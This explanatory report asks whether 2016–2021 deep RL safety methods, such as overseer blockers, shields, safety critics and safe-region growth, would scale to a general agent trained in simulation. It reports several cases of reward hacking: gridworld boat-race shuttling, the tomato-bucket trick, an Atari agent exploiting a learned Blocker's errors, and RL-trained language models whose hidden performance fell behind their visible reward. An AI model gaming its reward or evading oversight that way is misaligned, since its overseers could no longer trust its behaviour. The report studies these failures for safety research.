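# How far deep reinforcement learning safety techniques would scale to a general agent trained in simulation

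## What does it mean for a safety method to scale to a general agent trained in simulation?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Deep RL does this with neural networks. Between about 2016 and 2021, while deep RL was producing programs that beat the best human players of Go and StarCraft II, researchers developed methods to keep such agents from doing harm, either while they learned or because a designer had specified their goal badly. They tested most of these methods in small worlds that they had built themselves and understood completely. Then language models came to dominate AI, and much of the safety research shifted to them. The older methods are of practical interest again because a company with more than a billion dollars set out in 2026 to build a general agent by RL, without human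 data.

In this report, a safety method scales if it still prevents harm when the agent is far more capable, and its world far larger, than anything the method's inventors tested. A method can train smoothly on a network a thousand times larger and still fail to prevent harm if it depends on something that only the small world provided, such as a designer who could list every hazard.

### A household robot

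Suppose a household robot has to carry dirty cups from the living room to the dishwasher. The state is everything about the flat and the robot that affects what happens next, including where the cups are, which doors are open and how full the battery is. The robot's cameras and joint sensors give it only a partial view of the state, called an observation, so it has to remember the cup behind the sofa when the cup is out of view. At each time step it takes an action, such as a small movement of the wheels or the gripper. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing that action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) formally defines a policy as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action.

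The reward is a number that the training software issues after every step. Let it be 1 when a cup lands in the dishwasher and 0 at all other times. Since an action may pay off only much later, many agents also learn to estimate value, the total reward they can expect from now on if they keep to their policy. Designers usually make distant rewards count for less: they multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. The value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is then

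$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance may bring. Training adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely.

Now suppose a vase stands on the floor. The direct route to the dishwasher takes 20 steps and knocks the vase over, while the route around it takes 30. With $\gamma = 0.99$, delivering the cup is worth about 0.82 by the direct route and 0.74 by the longer one, so a well-trained robot breaks the vase. This is not a malfunction, because the reward function has no term for the vase and any time saved, however small, outweighs breaking it.

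### From game players to a "superlearner"

The general agent trained in simulation descends from programs that play games. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, traces the line through Silver's work on AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players in 2016; AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi; MuZero, which learned games without being given their rules; and AlphaStar, which mastered StarCraft II. Each was superhuman at its games but had no use outside them.

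DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) then tried to train agents for a broad range of tasks. It built XLand, a generator of 3D worlds with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. Each player's goal is a logical formula over simple relations like holding, seeing or being near something, such as "be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent". At every step, the software checks the formula against the simulator's exact state and gives a reward of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play.

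The agents practised on about 700,000 games, while a filter selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for their current ability. After five generations, each of which began by copying the best agent of the previous one, the final agent earned some reward in every held-out test task that a person could have solved. "Some reward" can mean reward on a single step, so this result measures breadth more than mastery. The agent could still be inventive. When placed below a ledge with no ramp, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Throwing objects around is an excellent habit in XLand, where an object that a player removes with the tagging gadget comes back after three seconds and reward depends only on the goal, but it would be a poor habit in the flat with the vase.

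DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) took the idea further. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added rules to XLand that work like chemical reactions, so that two objects that touch may vanish and leave a third in their place. This gave XLand more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The team drew a pool of 25 billion and trained the single-agent version for 100 billion steps. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each, and between trials the simulator resets the world while the agent keeps its memory. After training, its network no longer changes, so all the learning happens in that memory. Extra trials raised AdA's score on over 80% of the test tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as fast as human players. It learned by trying a combination, reaching a dead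 end and doing better after the reset.

Ineffable Intelligence, the London company that Silver started after leaving Google DeepMind, wants to go much further in this direction. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls it the largest seed round Europe has seen. One cofounder, Wojciech Czarnecki, worked on both AlphaStar and XLand. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes the intended product as a "superlearner" that would learn everything from its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. The Decoder reports that Silver and the RL pioneer Richard Sutton had called in an earlier paper for agents that keep learning for months or years.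 Such an agent would still be experimenting long after it left the simulator.

A general simulation-trained agent is one that has learned broad abilities mainly by RL in simulated worlds and not from human text. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 do not fit this definition because they are built around language models, which first learn to predict what people have written. SIMA 2 acts in 3D games, but it is a hybrid. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned a Gemini model mostly on recordings of human play. The agent then improves by its own trial and error, with other Gemini models setting the tasks and scoring the results. Because it starts from a language model, a hybrid like this has already learned about objects such as vases from text before it encounters them in a simulation.

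It is still unclear whether the pure programme can succeed. The SIMA Team notes that early agents trained from scratch largely failed outside their training settings, and Zhu warns that learning from scratch by trial and error may take more resources than is practical. XLand and AdA only partly address the first concern, because their test tasks were new but still came from XLand.

### Five problems and four methods

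The safety research of the period took much of its agenda from a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed to study accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They named five problems and illustrated each with an office cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
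- Reward hacking: rewarded for an office free of visible mess, it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping strategies, but must not try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that worked in the office are dangerous on a factory floor.

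Four families of methods developed around this list. Safe exploration methods restrict what an agent may try, so that it can learn without serious or irreversible harm. Constrained RL adds a cost function, a second signal that records when something unsafe happens and how bad it is, and maximises reward while keeping expected cost below a set limit. In reward learning from clip comparisons, people watch two short recordings of the agent and pick the better one. The designer trains a network, the reward model, to predict these choices and uses its output as the reward. Impact measures score how much an action changes the world, and the designer subtracts this score from the reward to discourage side effects.

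Constrained RL is largely another approach to the exploration problem, and clip comparisons are relevant to both oversight and reward hacking. None of the four methods specifically addresses distributional shift, but it affects all of them because an agent trained in simulation eventually has to work outside it.

### Safety on a ten-by-ten grid

The typical test world was very small. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares on which the agent moves left, right, up or down. In most of them, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. Episodes last at most 100 steps, after which the world resets.

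These boards test safety because each has a second score besides the agent's reward. This score, the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers really wanted. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem when the reward and the performance function differ, and a robustness problem when they coincide but the reward is hard to earn reliably.

The side-effects world poses the same problem as the vase. A box blocks the direct route to the goal, and the agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short route scores 45 in visible reward and 35 in hidden performance, while the longer one scores 43 on both. An agent that maximises visible reward will therefore push the box into the corner,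 doing irreversible damage to gain two points.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each board. Both learned to collect high reward but scored badly on hidden performance in four of the five specification worlds. In the boat race, which gives 3 points for each arrow tile entered in the right direction, the agents moved back and forth over one tile instead of sailing round the course. In the tomato garden, which rewards agents for plants that look watered, they stood in a bucket that made every plant look watered.

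The algorithms did little better in the robustness worlds. When the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one square after training, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. On an island where the agent had to stay out of the water, both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Each observation included the distance to the nearest water, but neither algorithm had a mechanism for using it.

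Leike and colleagues say they expected A2C and Rainbow to fail the specification problems. An agent that never receives the hidden score cannot know that using a bucket is cheating and using a sprinkler is not. Leike and colleagues offered the gridworlds as minimal checks. An algorithm that is unsafe in them is unlikely to be safe in harder environments, but passing them is only weak evidence of safety. Researchers kept using them, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them among the field's benchmarks, along with Safety Gym, in which simple simulated robots steer around hazards on a flat plane.

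The boards are still useful for testing language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned them into text and gave them to several models without explaining the rules. In one world, a tile on the short route carries a 30-point penalty. The hidden score always includes this penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 28.09 in visible reward and 13.39 in hidden performance. This 14.7-point gap is close to the 15 points expected from an agent that crosses the tile every time, whether or not the supervisor is present. The model had therefore probably failed to treat the tile as forbidden, rather than cheating when the supervisor was absent.

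Çağatan and Zhao's training runs are stronger evidence. Small open models that had shown no gap between visible reward and hidden performance developed one when trained by RL on the visible reward. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with near 22 points of visible reward and near zero in hidden performance, using the same shuttling that A2C and Rainbow had learned in 2017.

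### Five questions to put to each method

The gridworlds had conveniences that a general agent's world may lack. Whether a method scales depends on which of these it needs, and five questions help identify them.

1. *Who supplies the danger signal?* On the island the designers computed the distance to water and handed it to the agent. XLand's software could do the same for any hazard that its programmers had thought to define. In the flat, somebody has to have decided beforehand that vases matter, and to have built a detector for broken ones. Leike and colleagues concede that in real applications the performance function is out of reach for the human designer as well as the agent.

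2. *Can mistakes be undone?* A gridworld starts afresh after at most 100 steps and AdA's world after at most 40 seconds. Real environments may offer no cheap resets, as Zhu points out. A method that learns what is dangerous from examples of disaster needs either a reset or a supply of disasters that somebody is willing to pay for.

3. *Can a person judge the behaviour?* Anyone who watches the boat shuttle over one tile can tell that something is wrong. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol is a harder case: the experts commenting on the match took it for a mistake, and it helped to win the game. Errors in the other direction happen too. One of the models that Çağatan and Zhao tested scored well on accepting shutdown, because it took the shutdown tile for something to collect and walked straight into it. They could find this out because the model puts its reasoning into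 words. An agent trained by RL alone need not produce any such text.

4. *Is there a known safe fallback?* In the gridworlds an agent that does nothing is safe. Some exploration methods hand control to a cautious backup policy when trouble is near, and many impact measures compare each action with doing nothing. A robot with a heavy box in its arms has no such option, since, as Amodei and colleagues observe, suddenly stopping can be anything but passive.

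5. *Does greater capability help the method or work against it?* Leike and colleagues drew the relevant distinction in 2017. An agent has a reason to overcome its own robustness problems, because falling into lava costs it reward, so progress in capability tends to help there. A faulty reward gives it no reason to correct the fault, and a more capable agent is likely to find the bucket sooner. Amodei and colleagues expected richer worlds to add to the trouble, with more things to damage and more ways to game the reward. For each method it therefore matters whether the agent gains or loses reward when the safeguard works as its designers intended.

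## How can an agent explore without doing damage it cannot undo?

Safety during learning and safety of the finished policy are different properties, and a method can provide one without the other. A robot that has learned to steer around every vase may have broken many during training. In a simulator, only the finished policy matters because each reset restores the vases, but in a real flat, breakages count from the start. An agent that keeps learning for months or years, as Silver and Sutton propose, never has a finished policy, so it can be safe only if it is safe while it learns.

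Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, note that benchmarks usually report the finished policy's reward and cost, and that some add the average cost per step over all of training. They object that such aggregate figures treat a rare severe lapse like frequent mild ones. In their toy environment, an agent should approach the centre of a circle without entering a grey zone. Two paths can have similar costs even though one spends eight steps in a row inside the zone and the other at most three. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. Even this measure is too lenient for damage that nobody can undo, such as a broken vase, because one step is enough to cause it and what matters is whether any unsafe step occurs.

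*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action during training, meaning any action a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. Ordinary RL cannot meet this standard, because an agent without prior knowledge learns to avoid an action only after trying it or something similar. Newer work has not removed this difficulty. *SHAPO* (2026) makes policy updates more cautious where data are scarce, but it assumes that an agent early in training inevitably visits states it knows little about.

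The missing knowledge has to come from outside the agent's own trials. The simplest source is a programmer who writes down what the agent must not do. Amodei and colleagues say this is often enough for real projects, but they doubt anyone could anticipate every failure of an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Researchers have tried four other sources: a person who watches the agent, a model of the world, a record of failures, and a small region already known to be safe.

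### A person who blocks bad actions

Saunders and colleagues put a person between the agent and three Atari games. At every step the person sees the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead and the agent receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's recorded decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, it replaces the person permanently.

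Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one event in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. A researcher watched for about four and a half hours with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

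Road Runner is the more instructive case because the agent can gain points by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it replays part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to block this because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

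Through random exploration and a reward for dying, the agent was in effect searching for the Blocker's errors, although it had no plan to defeat the Blocker. A more capable agent would presumably search faster. In Pong, by contrast, where the catastrophe was a single, easily recognised paddle position, the Blocker stopped even an agent that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

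Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were free to cause catastrophes but received large penalties for them, and these agents never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier as it learns new things. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Freezing the network reduced attempted catastrophes from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and also making it always choose its most probable action reduced them to zero. AdA would not forget in this way because its network stays fixed after training, but an agent that keeps updating its network might, and would then need its Blocker indefinitely.

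The larger obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time $C$ that a person has to spend as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which makes a little over four hours. But $\rho$ was low only because a beginner blunders constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent already trained to avoid it in a similar environment, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. A competent agent fresh from a simulator is just such an agent, so its competence makes the overseer's job longer.

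Rare dangers also increase the time a person must spend watching the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges the agent can fall from, an agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room, and a person would need at least a year to watch them. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to Minecraft. They suggest calling the person only when the agent nears something unfamiliar, but this requires a detector that never misses a new kind of danger.

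They also chose catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment. Stepping in that late may not prevent the loss of a point in Pong, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To catch such errors, an overseer needs to understand the task about as well as the agent does, which is hard when the agent is the better player.

Robotics researchers have since sharply cut the human labour needed for familiar tasks. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five jobs, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. Compared with an established method that uses a human operator, their system cut the average human intervention rate from 54% to 0.77% and raised average success from 84% to 90%. It learns when to let the RL policy act, when to steer the arm back to a human-demonstrated path, and when to run a scripted routine for the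 task. A person can still override it. These interventions rescue unproductive attempts as well as dangerous ones, so the figures do not measure how many accidents the system prevented. The reduction in labour also depends on demonstrations and scripts for each job, which nobody can prepare for tasks that a general agent will set itself.

### A shield computed from a model of the world

If engineers know how the world responds to the agent's actions, software can work out which actions are dangerous before the agent tries any. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". They use the rules and a simplified model of the environment to compute a shield, a program that lets through only actions that cannot lead to a violation.

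One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, while between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent must learn to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The software treats the problem as a game against an opponent who may choose the worst flows the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can always avoid losing and forbids any action that might leave this set. If the valve opened at 94 litres, 6 more could arrive before it was allowed to close, filling the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93.

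The shield can either limit the agent to a list of safe actions or check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. With replacement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because choosing them has no bad consequences. The shield therefore has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank in about two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In all tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. In one test, the Atari game Seaquest, the shield had to make a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator's internal state. A shield in the flat would first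 have to recognise a vase from camera images.

A shield does not depend on how the agent works, which favours scaling. A far stronger learner could use the same shield, provided that the model behind it still covers everything the learner can do. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state of the world. The shield's guarantee also lapses if the environment does something the model excludes, because the underlying game then counts as won for the controller, whatever happens next. An open-ended agent is likely to reach such situations often, since much of what it does is explore what is possible.

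*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that vetoes need not limit how well the agent performs, which was an older worry. A safety filter does the same job as a shield but operates directly on the original world, which may be continuous, instead of a simplified version with finitely many states. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of failure states, and let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid $\mathcal{F}$ forever. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

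The theorem has three parts. An agent training behind a perfect filter never fails, whatever its policy. An RL algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges behind the filter. And if the agent's policy $\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the filtered world, then the policy actually executed, $\pi$ plus filter, satisfies

$$V_{\pi+\text{filter}}(s) \;\ge\; V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \in \Omega^*,$$

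where $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest value that any safe policy can reach. The idea behind the last part is simple. The filter never alters a safe policy, so the best safe policy remains available, and everything that passes through the filter is safe, so nothing can beat it.

The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts inside $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the rules of the world stay fixed. The last assumption is less plausible when people adapt to a robot. The first matters most, because the theorem shows the benefit of a perfect filter but not how to obtain one. Oh and colleagues report that the exact computation does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their test environments in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, have more than 40 observation dimensions, so they trained neural networks in the simulator to approximate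 the filter.

They tried two versions on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. One version uses the network to check whether the proposed action is safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered comparison method. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a cautious fallback policy, and allows the action if the simulated car then stops safely. With this version, the car committed no violations in five training runs on each task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered agents.

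The perfect record depended on the filter simulating the future accurately and on a stationary car staying safe forever. Neither condition holds in the flat, where standing still is not always safe, especially when the robot is holding a heavy box. Someone must also have defined failure. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes standard filters as learning from a failure set that the designer encodes in advance, for an operating domain that the designer has also fixed.

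### Critics that learn to predict failure

A safety critic needs less advance knowledge. It is a network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail in the future if it takes a given action now, and it learns this from experience. The designer has to supply only a signal $c_t$ that is 1 when a failure has happened and 0 otherwise. It is much easier to detect that a robot has fallen over than to describe every movement that leads to a fall. The critic spreads this signal backwards through time:

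$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

With a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ of 0.9, a failure certain to happen in 20 steps has a risk score of only 0.12, so a critic that discounts future risk this heavily can let the agent take the first steps towards a disaster. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces hand-designed constraints with a learned critic, but it has a similar limit because the critic predicts safety over a fixed number of steps.

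The critic needs examples of failure to learn from. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the agent first trains the critic by exploring where failure does little harm, such as in a simulation or on a robot moving slowly. It then learns a new task while the critic rules out actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and manipulation with a five-fingered hand, this led to substantially fewer incidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than earlier methods did, and to faster learning.

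An inexperienced critic can be wrong in the dangerous direction. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train theirs to overestimate risk, especially for actions that are rare in its data. The agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and rejects those above the threshold. If none passes, it takes the least risky one anyway. In five simulated robot domains this reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that a newly updated policy will fail. For a discount factor of 0.99 it says that, with high probability,

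$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - 100\,\Delta + 9900\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure rate that the designer accepts, $\zeta$ is sampling error, $\Delta$ is the critic's overestimate, $\delta$ limits how far one update may change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy's actions can raise the risk in the worst state. Because of the factor of 9900, the bound can exceed 1, and so guarantee nothing, unless updates are tiny or the overestimate is large. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that an agent that learns only from its own experience must fail a few times.

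*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) collects examples of failure beforehand and adds a second policy. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. When the critic rates its proposed action as too risky, a recovery policy takes over and tries to reduce the risk. During training, the software records the outcome with the action the task policy proposed, even when the recovery policy acted instead, so that the task policy can learn what its proposals lead to. In six simulated domains, the method achieved between 2 and 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacle, it achieved three times as many.

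The advance knowledge in these tests came from staged accidents. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle from various starting points. In another task, the robot had to pull one block out of a group without toppling any, and they added noise to the controls near the block so that the robot would often knock something over. They supplied 20,000 recorded steps for this task. The method still worked with 1,000 but got much worse with fewer, and it performed poorly when they skipped training on the recordings. Staging accidents is reasonable when the damage is toppled blocks or broken cheap cups, but nobody will stage house fires or injuries. A critic trained only on toppled blocks has no data for estimating the danger of a gas hob.

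Even when the critic detects danger, the safety policy may fail to prevent a mistake. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) compares several pretrained safety policies. One led to no mistakes over three runs, and the worst led to more than 25. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken control, because the switch came too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise found that in most of their tasks the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. They suggest that the critic could call a person instead, but this helps only if the person can react in time and knows what to do.

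Thananjeyan and colleagues describe an earlier method for avoiding irreversible damage that doesn't need a list of disasters. Other researchers trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting state, so that the agent learns only behaviour it can reverse. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that full resets can be impractical or inefficient. The method would also exclude a good deal of useful work that can't be undone, such as cracking an egg.

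Researchers still use critics, often still in small worlds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) builds a shield from a learned critic and tests it on maps. Its neural version takes three numbers as input. A simpler version stores its estimates in a table and starts by rating every choice in every situation as 50% safe. This starting value contains no information about the hazards, so the critic has to learn about them entirely from experience.

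### Growing a region known to be safe

The most careful approach starts from behaviour known to be safe and extends it a little at a time. Suppose a robot can carry a full cup at 0.2 metres a second without spilling. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, estimates how much would spill at other speeds. If the spill at 0.25 metres a second would be acceptable even at the top of the error bar, the robot may try that speed. The new measurement shrinks the error bars for nearby speeds, which may make a slightly higher speed acceptable too.

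Methods of this kind have worked on real systems, with guarantees of safety throughout learning. But As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, explain that most of them keep an explicit set of safe policies, which is feasible only when a policy has a handful of adjustable numbers. A deep network has far too many. ActSafe instead learns a model of how the world responds to actions, together with the model's uncertainty, and judges policies by what they would do in that model. It admits a new policy $\pi$ if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ already in the safe set:

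$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi', f) + D(\pi,\pi') \le d.$$

The first term is the expected cost of $\pi'$ under the worst world model $f$ that still fits the data. $D$ is an upper bound on the extra cost that the difference between the two policies could cause, and $d$ is the highest cost the designer accepts. The agent first picks the policies in the safe set whose consequences are most uncertain under the model, because their results do most to enlarge the set. It then pursues the reward.

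ActSafe, a method from As and colleagues, provably keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability. The designer must provide a known cost function and at least one safe policy to start from, and the dynamics must be smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model. In simulated tasks with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur costs, although it ended with a higher reward.

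Gaussian processes are hard to use with camera images, so for visual tasks As and colleagues replaced them with an ensemble of neural networks and treated disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than the methods they compared it with, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. But they write that safety is impractical for a randomly initialised network without prior knowledge, so they gave every method 200,000 initial steps to collect data without a direct penalty for unsafe behaviour. They compare this period, less than 5% of the total steps, to supervised practice. So the strict result from the pendulum did not carry over to images, where the agent first needed a period in which it could act unsafely.

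The safe region can also grow towards the agent's goal. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, the estimated safe set for a pendulum on a cart expanded first towards high reward and only later towards its full extent. This might suit a general agent better than mapping everything that is safe, since most of an open world is irrelevant to any one task.

A safe starting region is probably the easiest of these requirements to meet outside the laboratory. A robot can begin slowly, in an empty room, with soft objects. Extending the region is harder, because the method infers that a new action is safe from its similarity to an old one. This works for water levels and walking speeds, where a small change in behaviour has a small effect, but it works badly for the vase, where one centimetre separates a clean pass from a collision. A cautious designer can assume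 that effects may be that abrupt, but then the safe region hardly grows. The ensemble has a related weakness, because its networks may all predict that pushing a vase is harmless if none of them was trained on an example of one breaking.

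## Does training in simulation make safe exploration unnecessary?

Training in a simulator seems to remove the need for safe exploration. If the household robot breaks a thousand vases in a simulated flat, nobody gets hurt and the next reset restores them. The robot could make its mistakes there, with no overseer, shield or critic, and move to the real flat once it had stopped making them.

Training in simulation does make safe exploration unnecessary for some tasks. A simulator can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, so AlphaZero could lose any number of practice games without doing any harm, and it had nothing left to learn from a real board. A flat is much harder to reproduce, and a general agent would encounter many places that nobody had simulated.

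In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver says simulation will also help with safety by letting developers see how an agent behaves towards others, including lesser intelligences. Ravi Mhatre, whose firm Lightspeed Ventures backs the company, adds that Silver's approach may produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour.

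Watching agents in simulation could reveal problems. A developer who saw an agent mistreat weaker agents there would have good reason not to release it. Good behaviour would be less reliable evidence of safety, because the weaker agents are also programs, and the agent may treat them well only because cooperation earns reward in the simulator. Silver gave WIRED few details of the simulations, so it is hard to judge how closely their inhabitants would resemble people.

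### An agent that keeps learning keeps experimenting

Even if mistakes in simulation are harmless, safe exploration is unnecessary only if the mistakes end when training does. AdA already fails this condition, because it still experiments on every new task after training. Silver goes further, telling WIRED that he wants systems that can "learn and learn and learn forever". How much such a system would have to experiment depends on how good it is meant to become.

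*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that one natural standard of learning leads to disaster. Much of RL theory assumes that the world is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. A simulator with a reset button comes close to meeting this assumption. The paper drops it. The agent may face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with no resets.

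Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and colleagues rescale value so that it does too. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1 as } t \to \infty,$$

where $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy could reach from that point. In other words, wherever the agent finds itself, it must eventually act as well as its position allows. This is lenient in one respect. A robot lying at the bottom of the stairs with broken wheels meets the standard, because no policy could do better from there.

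Even so, to meet the standard, the agent must try everything. Suppose the robot has driven down the stairs $n$ times, gained nothing, and never does it again. Its experience also fits a world that is identical so far but in which the next trip down the stairs would bring maximum reward forever. That world's probabilities are also computable, so the robot has to do well there too, and it permanently falls short by staying off the stairs. The same reasoning applies for every $n$. The robot must therefore return to the stairs, and to every other course of action that a program could describe, infinitely often.

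This proof requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the real world brings the agent's value close to 1, the value of near-maximal reward forever. An agent that already had such rewards would lose little by ignoring the stairs.

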